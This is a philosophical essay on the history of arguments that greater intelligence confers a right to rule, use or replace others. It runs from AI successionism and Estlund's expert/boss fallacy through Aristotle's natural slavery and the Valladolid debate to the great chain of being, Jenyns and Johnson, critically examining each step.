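# The great chain of being and the history of ranking minds by intelligence

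## How a ranking of minds becomes a claim to precedence

Some technologists hold that an artificial intelligence more intelligent than humans would deserve to take over from them, a view called AI successionism. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has asked why an AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if its greater intelligence made that possible. Google co-founder Larry Page argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong, according to a newspaper essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

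Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, traces the idea that mental ability confers a right to power back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) follows this idea through colonial conquest and nineteenth-century skull measurement to eugenics, the programme of changing a population's heredity by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others from doing so. For much of the two thousand years after Plato, European rulers appealed instead to divine or inherited right, and their subjects prized piety above cleverness. Mental ability came back into politics in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest.

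### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument has four parts.

1. The scale claim: minds line up on a single scale of intelligence or reason.
2. The placement claim: one being or group stands above another on that scale, as some measure seems to show.
3. The worth claim: a higher place on the scale gives a being greater moral worth.
4. The precedence claim: the higher being may therefore rule the lower one, use it or replace it.

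None of these claims follows from the one before it. Suppose two housemates, Ruth and Colin, go to the same pub quiz every week, and at the end of the year Ruth has 410 points and Colin has 290. One friend might object that nobody is simply "better at quizzes", because Ruth knows chemistry and rivers, Colin knows football and old songs, and the totals depend on how many questions of each sort the quizmaster writes. This friend denies the scale claim. A second friend accepts that general quiz ability exists but doubts that Ruth has more of it, since her sister wrote the questions and Colin missed a month with flu. This friend denies the placement claim. A third grants that Ruth is better but denies the worth claim, pointing out that when both housemates have toothache, hers doesn't matter more than his. Even someone who thinks Ruth's toothache does matter more, and that she should therefore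 get the first dentist's appointment, would still need another reason to let her run Colin's bank account, make him do her laundry or rent his room to a cleverer lodger.

Some versions of the argument skip the third step and go straight from "she knows better" to "she should decide", without addressing whose pain counts for more. Political philosophers have studied this shortcut as epistocracy, or rule by those who know. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critical review in the journal *Res Publica*, sets out the reasoning: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if such answers exist, those who know them should rule; so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny the first premise and treat political answers as matters of personal preference. Others deny the second and say that people share the relevant knowledge evenly. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither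 reply conclusive and attacks the third premise.

Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he concedes that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that this gives them authority. In an exchange at Cato Unbound (2006), he replied to the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A further premise has to connect expertise to authority. Estlund argues that the fact that economists made a decision is not enough, because some reasonable citizens could doubt the economists, and so not every citizen can be expected to accept their expertise as a justification for enforcing the result.

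This doesn't rule out putting experts in charge. Patients generally accept that a surgeon decides where to cut. But the surgeon's authority over a particular patient comes from that patient's consent, and a better surgeon without that consent would not have the same authority. Anyone arguing from ability to authority therefore has to supply the missing premise, and the debate should then focus on whether that premise is true.

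In practice people seldom state all the steps, and the word "intelligence" makes it easy to miss one. Cave treats it as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call someone intelligent is to report something about how they solve problems, and usually also to praise them. A listener who has accepted the placement claim may therefore have half accepted the worth claim without noticing. Cave also cautions that psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, is not discredited because some people used intelligence to defend a hierarchy. A person can think the tests measure something real and still reject everything after step two.

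The first two steps can be partly separated. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) grants that intelligence, unlike distance or time, has no single indisputable measure. He still thinks that humans are about to lose their place as the most intelligent thing on the planet, if they haven't already. His evidence is a list of performances: gold medals at the International Math Olympiad, solutions to difficult open problems, and A's in graduate classes. These views are consistent, because a placement claim doesn't need a single scale if one being outdoes another at every mental task. It would then rank higher however the tasks were weighted. Smith says that humans still do some cognitive things better, though he expects this to end. As long as the lead holds on only some tasks, someone has to decide how much each task counts, and the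 placement claim depends on the scale claim again.

Smith illustrates the danger with his pet rabbit, which bit his finger by accident. He needed only a band-aid, but a tiger would have killed him. The comparison is about what a stronger being is able to do, while a claim to precedence is about what it is permitted to do. Sutton moves directly from ability to permission when he asks why a smarter AI shouldn't be more powerful.

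### To rule, to use and to replace

A claim to precedence over another being can be a claim to rule it, to use it or to replace it, and a good argument for one of these is rarely an argument for the others. Ruling a being means making decisions that bind it. Using it means treating its labour, body or life as a means to one's own ends. Replacing it means taking its place in the world, whether by killing it, preventing its offspring or letting it die out.

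Ruling is the easiest of the three to defend, because it doesn't require any claim that the ruler is worth more. Parents rule a seven-year-old, but hardly anyone infers that the child's life matters less than theirs, or that they may sell the child or exchange the child for a more intelligent one. People who defend rule over adults usually borrow from this model and say that being ruled is good for the ruled. Aristotle said this even of slaves.

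The same separation appears in the dispute over AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains in *Against Against Handover* that critics conflate two positions. He defines "true successionism" as the belief that AIs should take over, killing humans or trampling on their interests. "Handoverism" is the belief that humans should put their own interests first, and that AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. He rejects the first and finds the second plausible, because he sees a state as a kind of service provider and thinks people may reasonably automate services. Estlund's question applies to a robot legislator as much as to an economist, and Alexander partly answers it with a scenario in which a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president and voters choose. His argument for letting AIs rule does not claim that they have greater worth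 than humans.

Using other beings is different, as the ordinary treatment of animals shows. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021) describes a runaway trolley that will hit one human unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill five sheep. Clarke and Savulescu say most people would think it permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to divert the trolley. Many people also think it permissible to eat animals and to run harmful experiments on them for human benefit. The defence of all this rests entirely on the claim that the animals' lives count for less, and nobody argues that it is good for them. Clarke and Savulescu add that, by the same reasoning, beings with higher moral standing than ours might think themselves entitled to eat us, experiment on us and sacrifice many of us to save one of their own.

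Justifying the replacement of a lower sort of being requires a further claim beyond those that justify using it. A farmer who eats mutton still wants there to be sheep next year. To justify ending a line of beings, someone has to hold that the world goes better with the higher sort in the lower sort's place, and that this gain outweighs whatever the lower sort loses. A eugenicist can hold this without proposing to kill anybody, since controlling who has children can also end a line over a few generations.

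### Moral status, with and without a ceiling

"Moral worth" is a loose phrase, and philosophers mostly prefer "moral status". *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a thing has moral status if and only if it matters morally for its own sake, however little. A fingernail has none, and its owner needs no reason to cut it off and throw it away. A dog has moral status if its suffering is a reason to stop hurting it for the dog's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else.

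Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, which people ordinarily grant to adult humans. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer, even for the sake of other beings that also matter. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. The presumption may give way when a very large number of lives are at stake, though even then there is something to regret.

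A difference in treatment doesn't always reflect a difference in status. A rescuer who saves a woman rather than a rabbit might think that both have the same status but that the woman loses more by dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against inferring a being's status from the strength of the reasons to save it. A defender of precedence may point to a case in which everyone would save the cleverer being, but the case may not show that this being has greater worth.

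Most accounts tie full moral status to some mental capacity, such as self-awareness, practical reasoning or the ability to care about things. These capacities come in degrees, which raises the question of whether a being's status changes as the capacity grows.

On the threshold view, every being above a certain level of capacity has full and equal moral status, no matter how far above that level it is. Voting ages work the same way, since citizens of nineteen and eighty each get one vote. The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats personhood like this. In his view, a person is a being that can reason practically, hold others accountable and be held accountable itself, and once a being has these capacities, how well it reasons makes no difference to its status.

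On the scalar view, moral status rises with the degree of the capacity and has no upper limit. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, uses wealth as the model of a scalar concept, since more money always makes its owner wealthier.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two views can differ. In this example, a test of reasoning measures the one capacity that matters, the threshold is 50 points, and status on the scalar view is the score divided by 100.

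| Being | Score | Status on the threshold view | Status on the scalar view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 10 | less than full | 0.1 |
| Colin | 80 | full | 0.8 |
| Ruth | 120 | full | 1.2 |
| Machine | 1,200 | full | 12 |

On the threshold view, a rescuer who can save either the machine or Colin has no reason of status to prefer one to the other. On the scalar view the machine counts for as much as ten Ruths or fifteen Colins. Ruth also counts for one and a half Colins, so the scalar view has already ranked the housemates before any machine comes into it. Most people reject that result. They think that Colin's right not to be killed is exactly as strong as Ruth's. (The arithmetic is cruder than the philosophy. Full moral status is mainly a barrier against certain treatment, and barriers don't multiply as neatly as weights do.)

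A position in between relies on what Agar, following a taxonomy by the philosopher Thomas Douglas, calls a weak threshold. Above it, moderate improvements in the capacity make no difference, but very large ones might. The usual threshold view assumes a strong threshold, above which no improvement makes any difference. Agar's example of a weak threshold is a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal and still sit in the same class, though there is a class above theirs. If moral status worked like that, with a second threshold at 1,000 points, Ruth and Colin would be equals and the machine would outrank them both.

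A threshold protects only the beings above it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* states in its introduction that a theory must justify both the property that confers status and the degree of it that a being needs. An infant would score below a sheep on many tests of reasoning. Clarke and Savulescu note that many slave-owning societies assumed the people they enslaved had a lesser moral status, and that defenders of slavery appealed to supposed natural differences between kinds of human. Someone who believed this could have fully accepted the threshold view and wrongly placed enslaved people below the threshold.

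### What to ask of a ranking

The same few questions apply to any historical ranking of minds. The first is whether people were ranking souls, species, races, families or individuals, since evidence about one of these may not apply to another. The second is what measure they used and who designed it. When the designers also come out on top, somebody else needs to check the ranking. The third is what happened to those ranked lower, including whether others ruled them, used them or set about replacing them.

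It also helps to find the step the conclusion depends on, which may not be the longest. A writer can fill a book with measurements and then move to a policy in one sentence about what the higher-ranked deserve.

Critics can object to different steps of the argument. A critic who shows that a researcher measured skulls badly refutes one claim about who ranks where, but may have to start again when another researcher brings a better instrument. Critics don't need to dispute the measurements if they deny that a bigger skull gives its owner any rights over other people.

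## Aristotle's ladder of souls and the defence of slavery

Plato's *Republic*, written in Athens in the fourth century BCE, contains the best-known early argument that the wise should rule. Its main speaker, Socrates, compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors fight over the helm, though none has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one man who understands the stars and winds as a useless stargazer. Plato would put philosophers in charge of the city, and he allows women to qualify. These rulers must live in common without private wealth, so that they govern for the city's good and don't use their subjects for gain. Late in the dialogue, Plato adds that a person whose reason is too weak to govern him is better off as the slave of someone governed by reason.

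Aristotle (384–322 BCE) studied with Plato for about twenty years and developed that last idea much further. He also wrote extensively on animals. His ranking of living things is separate from his defence of slavery, though the two are easily confused. In his zoology he ranks kinds of living thing by several measures, while in his defence of slavery he ranks human beings by a capacity that he attributes to the whole species in his zoology.

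### Three ways to rank living things

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle uses "soul" for whatever makes a body a living body, so plants have souls too. He sorts living things by the powers of their souls. Plants take in food, grow and reproduce, but don't perceive. Animals do all this and also perceive, at least by touch, and since whatever perceives also feels pleasure and pain, every animal has desires. Some animals can also move from place to place. Humans can think as well, and any mortal being that thinks has all the other powers. Aristotle compares the series to geometrical figures, in which a square potentially contains a triangle because its diagonal divides it into two. An animal ranks above a plant because it has all the plant's powers and others too, even if it is no better at feeding itself.

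He assigns thought to "man and possibly another order like man or superior to him". Medieval Christians later filled that space with angels.

*The History of Animals* describes a more gradual progression than these distinct powers suggest. Nature passes from lifeless things to plants, and from plants to animals, in steps so small that nobody can say where the boundaries fall. Aristotle's hard cases include the pinna, a large shellfish that stays rooted to one spot, and the razor-shell, which dies if someone pulls it out of its burrow. He finds courage, gentleness, cunning and something like sagacity in many animals, and says that some of these traits differ from ours only in amount, while others are merely analogous to ours. He thinks a small child hardly differs psychologically from an animal. But he also draws a sharp line by saying that only humans can deliberate, and his defence of slavery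 depends on that capacity.

*On the Generation of Animals* contains a third ranking, which uses the completeness of an animal's young at birth. Aristotle explains the differences by the heat and moisture of the parent's body. There are five grades:

1. Humans, horses, dolphins and other animals that carry live young from the start.
2. Sharks and other cartilaginous fishes, which form eggs inside the body and then bear live young.
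3. Birds and most reptiles, which lay eggs that are complete when laid.
4. Scaly fishes, crustaceans, octopuses and their relatives, whose eggs go on growing after they leave the parent.
5. Insects, which produce a grub.

Thinking plays no part in this ranking. Dolphins share the top grade with humans, and sharks rank above eagles even though both have the same powers of soul, since both perceive, desire and move about. The order depends on moisture as well as heat. Aristotle says that birds are hotter than sharks but drier, and sharks rank higher because of their extra moisture. He also notes that familiar ways of grouping animals overlap. Some two-footed animals lay eggs and some don't, and the same is true of animals with four feet or none.

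Aristotle thus ranked things on several scales, with different results. He also made claims about worth, saying in the same chapter that soul is better than body and living better than not living, and that the male principle in reproduction is better and more divine than the female material. Apart from such remarks about sex, these rankings put all humans on one rung, so he needed a division among humans to defend slavery.

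### The argument for natural slavery

Aristotle reports in *Politics* that some people think a master's rule is contrary to nature, and therefore unjust, because the difference between slave and free exists only by law. He doesn't name these critics, but Schofield, in *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery*, connects their view with the sophists, the professional teachers of classical Greece, and cites two surviving remarks of this kind. Alcidamas said that God left all men free and that nature made no one a slave. Philemon, a comic playwright, wrote that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else.

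Aristotle starts his reply by defining a slave, without yet claiming that anyone fits the definition. He says a household needs tools, which can be lifeless, like a ship's rudder, or living, like a ship's lookout. On his definition, a slave is a living tool who belongs wholly to another person and serves that person's life. He adds that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves.

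Aristotle then asks whether anyone is a slave by nature. His premise is that every whole made of parts contains something that rules and something that obeys. In his examples, the soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites, humans rule tame animals, and men rule women. He holds that these arrangements benefit the ruled as well as the ruler, since tame animals, for instance, are safer under human rule. He concludes that any people who differ from others as much as body differs from soul, or animal from human, and who can do nothing better than bodily work, are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. In his view, such people share in reason enough to follow someone else's reasoning, but do not have reason themselves.

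Near the end of the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle says more specifically that slaves lack the ability to deliberate, that is, to work out what to do to reach a goal. He thinks the members of a household differ in this ability.

| Member of the household | Ability to deliberate, according to Aristotle | Kind of rule the free man exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Slave | none at all | a master's |
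| Wife | present, but "without authority" | constitutional, but he never gives up his turn |
| Child | present, but immature | a king's |

Aristotle doesn't explain why he thinks a woman's deliberation lacks authority. Schofield notes that Aristotle spends several chapters on slavery and argues that it is natural, but takes the inferiority of women as a fact. Schofield attributes that mistake to the fact that many women were pliant in a society that expected them to be.

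In the same part of the *Politics*, Aristotle says that ruler and subject differ in kind, and that a difference of degree is never a difference in kind. This rules out reading him as saying that a somewhat better reasoner may own a somewhat worse one. His position is closer to a threshold view than to a scalar one, with the natural slave below the threshold. This causes him trouble when he asks whether slaves can have virtues such as courage and justice. If they can, it is hard to see how they differ from free people, but it would be absurd to say they can't, because they are human and share in reason. His answer is that slaves have as much virtue as they need to do their work without cowardice or lack of self-control.

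Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that Aristotle can't have thought natural slaves were stupid, because he regarded non-Greeks as natural slaves and knew a good deal about them. Aristotle credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics, cited the Babylonians as astronomers, and knew that the Persian king Xerxes had moved an enormous army into Greece. On Heath's reading, natural slaves lack the ability to weigh every relevant consideration together and act on a settled idea of a good life, but they might be extremely intelligent in every other way. Heath compares this to his own difficulty with puzzles about rotated shapes. He understands the right answer when someone shows it to him but can't find it himself, and he says that if living well depended on such puzzles, he would be a natural slave.

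On this reading the argument has little to do with general intelligence, and its weakest step is the inference from needing guidance to being someone's tool. Suppose a man can mend any engine and will follow sound advice about money, but has never managed to plan more than a few days ahead. His sister would have a reason to look after his bills, but not to keep his wages. Schofield raises a similar objection. Aristotle compares slaves with children, and says that a father's rule aims mainly at the child's good, whereas a master's aims mainly at his own. If natural slaves are so like children, a father's kind of rule would seem to suit them better. Schofield thinks Aristotle could reply that a child will normally grow up to have long-term purposes and a natural slave never will. But this shows at most that the guidance must be permanent. The owner's right to the slave's labour still rests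 on the assertion that being used is good for the slave.

### No mark on the body

Even if we accept the argument so far, we still need a way to identify natural slaves, and Aristotle admits that their bodies are not a reliable sign. He says nature intends to give slaves bodies strong enough for labour and to make free men upright and fit for politics and war, but the opposite often happens, and a slave may have a free man's body. He adds that if some people's bodies surpassed others' as far as statues of the gods surpass men, everyone would agree that the inferior should serve the superior, and that the case is stronger still for souls. He treats the step from superiority to precedence as indisputable, and the difficulty for him is that the beauty of a soul is invisible.

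The following chapter rules out two more possible signs of a natural slave. Capture in war doesn't identify one, since the war may be unjust and an army may capture and sell people of the highest rank. Parentage is also unreliable, because nature may intend good parents to have good children, as people expect, but cannot always bring this about.

This undermines the claim that any particular person is a natural slave, which an owner needs to justify owning him, but it doesn't refute the general claim that natural slaves exist. A buyer at an Athenian market could not tell from a Thracian prisoner's broad shoulders, chains or parents whether the man could deliberate. He would have to watch the prisoner run his own life for a year or two, and buying him prevents that. After the sale, the owner is the person best placed to judge, but he stands to lose a slave if he finds that the man can deliberate.

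In practice, nationality served as the test for who was a natural slave. Aristotle observes that Greeks dislike calling other Greeks slaves and keep the word for barbarians, meaning non-Greeks, and he thinks they are trying to express his own idea of a natural slave. Elsewhere in the *Politics* he adds a theory about climate, which Heath reconstructs. The cold of Europe makes people spirited but poor at thinking, while the peoples of Asia are intelligent but lack spirit. The Greeks live in between and have both qualities. Heath points out that the theory would make northern Europeans like himself natural slaves. He adds that Aristotle thought of natural processes as strong tendencies with exceptions, so even if the theory were true, it wouldn't prove that any particular Thracian sold at the market was a natural slave.

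### A defence of slavery or a test it fails

Scholars disagree about how far Aristotle meant to defend slavery. Elliott (2022), in *Aristotle, slavery and us*, reads the first book of the *Politics* as a defence of slavery as natural and good for both sides, and calls the argument ingenious and abhorrent. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, calls the argument a qualified defence. He quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who considered defending slavery worse than merely accepting it. An essay in Public Seminar, by contrast, presents Aristotle as a cautious critic who raised doubts but took care to hide his own view.

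Schofield gives the most developed case for reading the doctrine as a standard. In the chapters on slavery, Aristotle never assumes that most people then enslaved in Greece were natural slaves, and he implies that some were not. An owner who took the theory seriously would have to ask whether his own slave was too shrewd and purposeful to be a natural slave. Aristotle also says that master and slave are friends with a common interest when the relation is natural, but that the opposite is true when it rests only on law and force. By that measure, slavery in many Greek households would not have counted as natural.

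But Aristotle seems not to have applied this standard very strictly. Heath concludes that Aristotle thought most human beings could be enslaved without injustice. He also quotes a later text in which Schofield himself says that Aristotle accepted most slaves in his own society as natural slaves, so the two readings are less opposed than they look. Aristotle could have used the theory to condemn much of the slavery that existed, but he didn't because of his low opinion of non-Greeks. A reader with a better opinion of foreigners could accept the whole theory and conclude that almost no one should be enslaved.

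### The debate at Valladolid

Almost nineteen centuries after Aristotle's death, two Spanish scholars argued over whether his doctrine applied to the peoples of the Americas. In 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman emperor, suspended new conquests there and summoned a panel of theologians and jurists to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could lawfully make war on the native peoples in order to rule and then convert them.

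The panel heard two men separately. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda had translated the *Politics* into Latin and had never crossed the Atlantic. Bartolomé de Las Casas was a Dominican friar and a former bishop of Chiapas, in southern Mexico. As a young settler in the Caribbean he had lived off forced native labour, but he had since spent decades campaigning against it. Sepúlveda spoke for about three hours, and Las Casas read from a Latin treatise for five days. The panel met again in 1551.

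Sepúlveda gave four reasons for war: the native peoples were barbarians who should by nature obey wiser nations; they committed idolatry and human sacrifice; war would rescue the victims; and conquest would make preaching easier and safer. Only the first reason depends on a ranking of minds. In an earlier dialogue, *Democrates secundus*, he ranked the native peoples below Spaniards as he ranked children below adults and women below men, and pointed to their lack of writing and written laws. He knew that they had cities and trade, but thought this proved only that they were not bears or monkeys. He didn't recommend selling them, but proposed that Spain rule them with a mixture of a master's authority and a father's, which it could relax as they became more civilised. He thought war had to come first, however, because he agreed with Aristotle that force is just against natural subjects who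 refuse to submit.

Las Casas spent most of his effort disputing the claim that the native peoples of the Americas were natural slaves. He said the word "barbarian" had several meanings. It could describe anyone who behaved savagely, as he thought Spanish soldiers had, or a people who had no written language or weren't Christian. Aristotle's natural slaves, he argued, were only those barbarians who had no laws or settled communities and hardly any use of reason. The native peoples didn't fit that description because they had rulers, laws, cities and skilled crafts, and they learned European arts quickly.

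He also drew on Aristotle's own view that nature usually achieves its purpose. Reason belongs to human nature, he argued, so people who lack it must be as rare as people born with one eye or a missing limb, and they couldn't make up whole nations. This argument against Sepúlveda didn't depend on any reports about Mexico or Peru.

Las Casas also denied the precedence claim, at least as a reason for war. The Romans had regarded the early inhabitants of Spain as barbarians, and he asked whether Sepúlveda thought this had entitled Rome to conquer them and divide them among its citizens. He was ready to reject Aristotle on this point, arguing that even real barbarians were made in God's image and that Christians owed them love and gentle persuasion.

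He didn't deny that natural slaves could exist, and he continued to measure peoples by their cities, laws and arts, so his argument would have given a weaker defence to a people with fewer of these. He also accepted that the pope had given the Spanish crown a special role in the Americas, provided it converted people peacefully. For years he had proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the colonies to spare the native population. He later condemned this proposal in his *History of the Indies*, which remained in manuscript for three centuries after his death.

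The panel never issued a collective verdict, and both men claimed to have won. Sepúlveda failed to get permission to print his dialogue in Spain, where it first appeared in 1892. The crown had already banned the enslavement of native people in most circumstances with the New Laws of 1542. It allowed conquests to resume within a few years of the debate. In 1573 it issued ordinances requiring officials to say "pacification" instead of "conquest" and to try peaceful means first. Settlers kept their encomiendas, royal grants entitling them to tribute and often labour from native communities. In Peru, the colonial government expanded a system of forced labour to supply the silver mines with workers.

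## The chain of being and minds above the human

Sepúlveda and Las Casas disagreed about how the peoples of the Americas compared with other human beings, but as Catholics they both believed that angels stood above every human. Most educated Europeans of their time, and for two centuries afterwards, put humans somewhere in the middle of a single order that ran from God at the top to bare matter at the bottom. This order is usually called the scala naturae, Latin for "ladder of nature", or the great chain of being. Believers in it who held that weaker minds may serve stronger ones had to say what angels, or the inhabitants of other planets, may do to people, as well as what people may do to animals, slaves or foreigners.

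### Lovejoy's three principles

The American historian Arthur Lovejoy wrote the standard account, *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), which practically founded the history of ideas as a subject. He found three principles in the chain, and the philosopher Oderberg quotes and examines all three in *Restoring the hierarchy of being* (2021).

- Plenitude: every kind of thing that could exist does exist.
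- Continuity: wherever a kind halfway between two existing kinds is possible, that kind exists too.
- Gradation: everything has a place on a single ladder, according to its degree of perfection.

Believers used these principles to explain why the world contains what it does. Lovejoy thought that without some such reason, the make-up of the world would be "but a whim or an accident". Someone who accepted plenitude could say that hedgehogs exist because they are possible, and a perfectly generous creator would not leave out a possible kind.

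Continuity follows from plenitude, because a missing intermediate kind would be a possible kind that doesn't exist. Gradation doesn't follow from either. A paint shop could stock every possible colour, with no gaps between shades, without any colour ranking above another. Gradation is the closest of the three principles to the scale claim, but it ranks oysters and stones as well as minds, and it ranks them by perfection, of which intelligence is only a part. Oderberg complains that Lovejoy gave gradation the least attention, although generations of illustrators depicted it by drawing the chain as a staircase.

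Other scholars have doubted that so many thinkers shared all three principles. Lovejoy accused medieval theologians of contradicting themselves, since a God who has to create every possible kind does not create freely. In the 1940s the philosophers Anton Pegis and Henry Veatch replied that he had misread Thomas Aquinas, the most influential of those theologians. Oderberg quotes another writer in the same tradition, who charged Lovejoy with an "amazing misunderstanding" of plenitude and offered a milder version, in which God freely chose a universe with every essential level of perfection. Under that version, God could still omit any number of possible kinds. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, objected in 1969 to the practice of tracing one idea through the centuries as if it existed independently of the people who held it. In 1976 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued that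 plenitude meant different things to different authors, depending on what each meant by "possible".

Nobody disputes that medieval and early modern writers ranked beings from lower to higher, but these criticisms affect what the ranking implied about humans. If every possible kind of being must exist, then humans must exist. A theologian who accepted only the milder version of this claim could be sure that a good creation would be varied, but not that it would include humans.

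### A world with nothing but angels

In the thirteenth century, Aquinas held that an angel is better than a stone, but that a universe containing angels and other things is better than one containing only angels. As Oderberg explains it, his reason is that God creates to communicate his goodness, which a single kind of creature would represent inadequately.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave a livelier version in his *Theodicy* (1710), a defence of God's justice. In section 124 he grants that virtue is the noblest quality a creature can have, but not the only good one. King Midas, he says, was less rich when he had only gold, and nobody sensible would fill a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil or smash all the china to own only gold cups. He adds that rational beings need non-rational things to think about. Leibniz concludes that a world with only rational creatures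 would contain less good than ours.

Aquinas and Leibniz accept that each angel is worth more than each human, but they deny that the world would therefore be better with angels in our place, because the value of a collection can depend on its variety as well as on the value of each item.

Leibniz's case for variety, however, gives a reason to keep some humans, perhaps a few thousand, but no reason to keep any particular one. A librarian who agreed with him would never throw out the last cookery book to make room for another Virgil, but might well throw out a duplicate. Leibniz noticed this difference between a kind and its members. Earlier in the *Theodicy* he says that God certainly values a man above a lion, but that it is hard to be sure God would prefer one man to the whole species of lions.

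Soame Jenyns, an English member of parliament, based a similar conclusion on happiness. In *A Free Inquiry into the Nature and Origin of Evil* (1757), he argues that if God had made only archangels, all the lower places would have stood empty, and the world would have lost the pleasures of millions of creatures, down to the insects on every leaf. He thinks some of these creatures are as happy as humans and more innocent. He also sees no conflict between their pleasures and those of their superiors, since a horse enjoying its pasture gives "no interruption" to anyone's contemplation of God. His argument depends on that assumption, because if a higher being could get more happiness from the pasture than the horse does, the same reasoning would favour removing the horse.

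### What a higher being may do to a lower one

Aquinas thought that every rank of being should exist, and also that less perfect things exist for the sake of more perfect ones, so animals may eat plants and people may kill and eat animals. But he did not think angels may use people this way. He taught that God cares for rational creatures for their own sake and for other creatures for the sake of the rational ones, and that angels have the task of guarding humans. In effect, he combined a ranking of minds with a threshold. Angels have far greater intellects than humans, but both are above the threshold because both are rational.

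In *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), the poem that popularised the chain in English, Alexander Pope imagines superior beings who watched Isaac Newton explain the laws of nature and "shew'd a Newton as we shew an Ape". Newton impresses them only as an animal doing something clever impresses a crowd at a fair. Pope wanted to humble human pride. He did not discuss Newton's rights or the fact that people who showed apes also owned them.

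Immanuel Kant borrowed the joke for a theory in *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755). He supposes that planets farther from the sun consist of lighter and finer matter, and that minds housed in finer bodies think better. The inhabitants of Mercury and Venus are therefore duller than humans, and those of Jupiter and Saturn are superior. In a sentence that the Swedenborg Foundation's *Swedenborg and the Plurality of Worlds* quotes, a Greenlander or a "Hottentot" (a European name for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa) would pass for a Newton among the duller beings, while Newton would seem an ape to the superior ones. Kant had observed none of these beings. His ranking of them rests on a guess about matter, and he gives no argument for the ranking of human peoples that the sentence implies.

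Kant also guessed that the inhabitants of the outer planets might be too wise to sin, and those of the inner planets too dull to be held responsible for it. If so, humans would have no reason to fear the higher beings. Jenyns's third letter argues that higher beings might harm humans, a conclusion Pope had avoided.

Jenyns wanted to explain how a good God could permit so much pain. He reasoned that humans are one link in a chain, with thousands of kinds below them and so presumably many above. Humans eat the animals below them, wear their skins, enslave some, torment others and kill millions for luxury or amusement. By analogy, he argued, beings above us probably live partly off our suffering and death, in ways we can no more understand than an ox can understand a banquet. They may "deceive, torment, or destroy us, for the ends only of their own pleasure". Some of the pain that seems pointless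 to us would then be useful to them.

Jenyns foresaw the reply that humans deserve better because they have reason, which is roughly what Aquinas would have said. Jenyns answered that this shows only "the importance of a Man to himself". He thought the gap between people and other animals, compared with the whole scale of existence, was like the difference in climate between the top and bottom of the sheet of paper he was writing on. Clarke and Savulescu later warned that beings of higher status might follow our own reasoning and treat us as we treat animals, but Jenyns had offered much the same inference as a consolation.

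He describes what people do to animals and then supposes that superior beings have the same "privileges" over us, without showing that people are entitled to hunt for amusement or torment what they catch. He even says that God's justice is as much concerned with the meanest insect as with the greatest man, which might imply that neither humans nor their superiors should torment the creatures below them. His analogy shows only that if a higher rank is enough to justify what we do to animals, it is enough to justify the same treatment of us.

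### Johnson's reply

Samuel Johnson, the critic and dictionary-maker, reviewed the book in the *Literary Magazine* in the year it came out. His *Review of a Free Enquiry* mocks Jenyns by carrying his analogy further. Johnson imagines that the higher beings, "hunters, whose game is man", have many sports like ours. They sink a ship now and then as we drown kittens, and they stand around a battlefield as we stand around a cockfight. They knock a man down with a stroke in the middle of his business as we shoot a bird in flight. Johnson supposes that they especially enjoy gout and kidney stones, because these last. Their best sport, he says, is one they sometimes have with a vain man, whose head they fill with nonsense until he writes a treatise on the scale of being.

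Johnson's joke rests on two serious objections. Jenyns admits that nobody can conceive how our pain benefits higher beings, and Johnson sees no difference between giving no reason and giving one that you admit is inconceivable. He also thinks the only point of studying evil is to learn to bear it better, and he doubts that anyone bears pain more calmly after being told that it entertains a spectator.

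Jenyns answered his mockers in the preface to a later edition. People who ask whether superior beings ride us, hunt us or roast us, he wrote, are like a peasant who can't believe in anything he hasn't seen in his own parish. He has a point, since ridicule doesn't disprove that such beings exist or use us. But Johnson's list does show that their greater wisdom would do little to excuse them. The ship they sink also brings to mind the kittens that people drown. Johnson doesn't pursue that thought in the review, but the following year, in his periodical *The Idler*, he attacked doctors who cut open living dogs out of curiosity.

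The two men also disagreed about ranks among people. Jenyns calls ignorance an opiate that lets the poor endure drudgery, and warns against taking it from them by "ill-judged and improper Education". He adds that folly can't be very painful, because fools don't notice it. Johnson replies that a weaker understanding can make one man "the slave, or tool, or property of another", and that the man who has it often feels it very keenly. Johnson was no democrat and suspected that a little learning could make a poor man discontented. But he asks how anyone is to know which children are "born to poverty", and calls it cruel to keep a family poor for generations because an ancestor was. He says he would be afraid to withhold schooling, in case he was indulging "the lust of dominion" while telling himself it was sound policy.

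### Missing rungs

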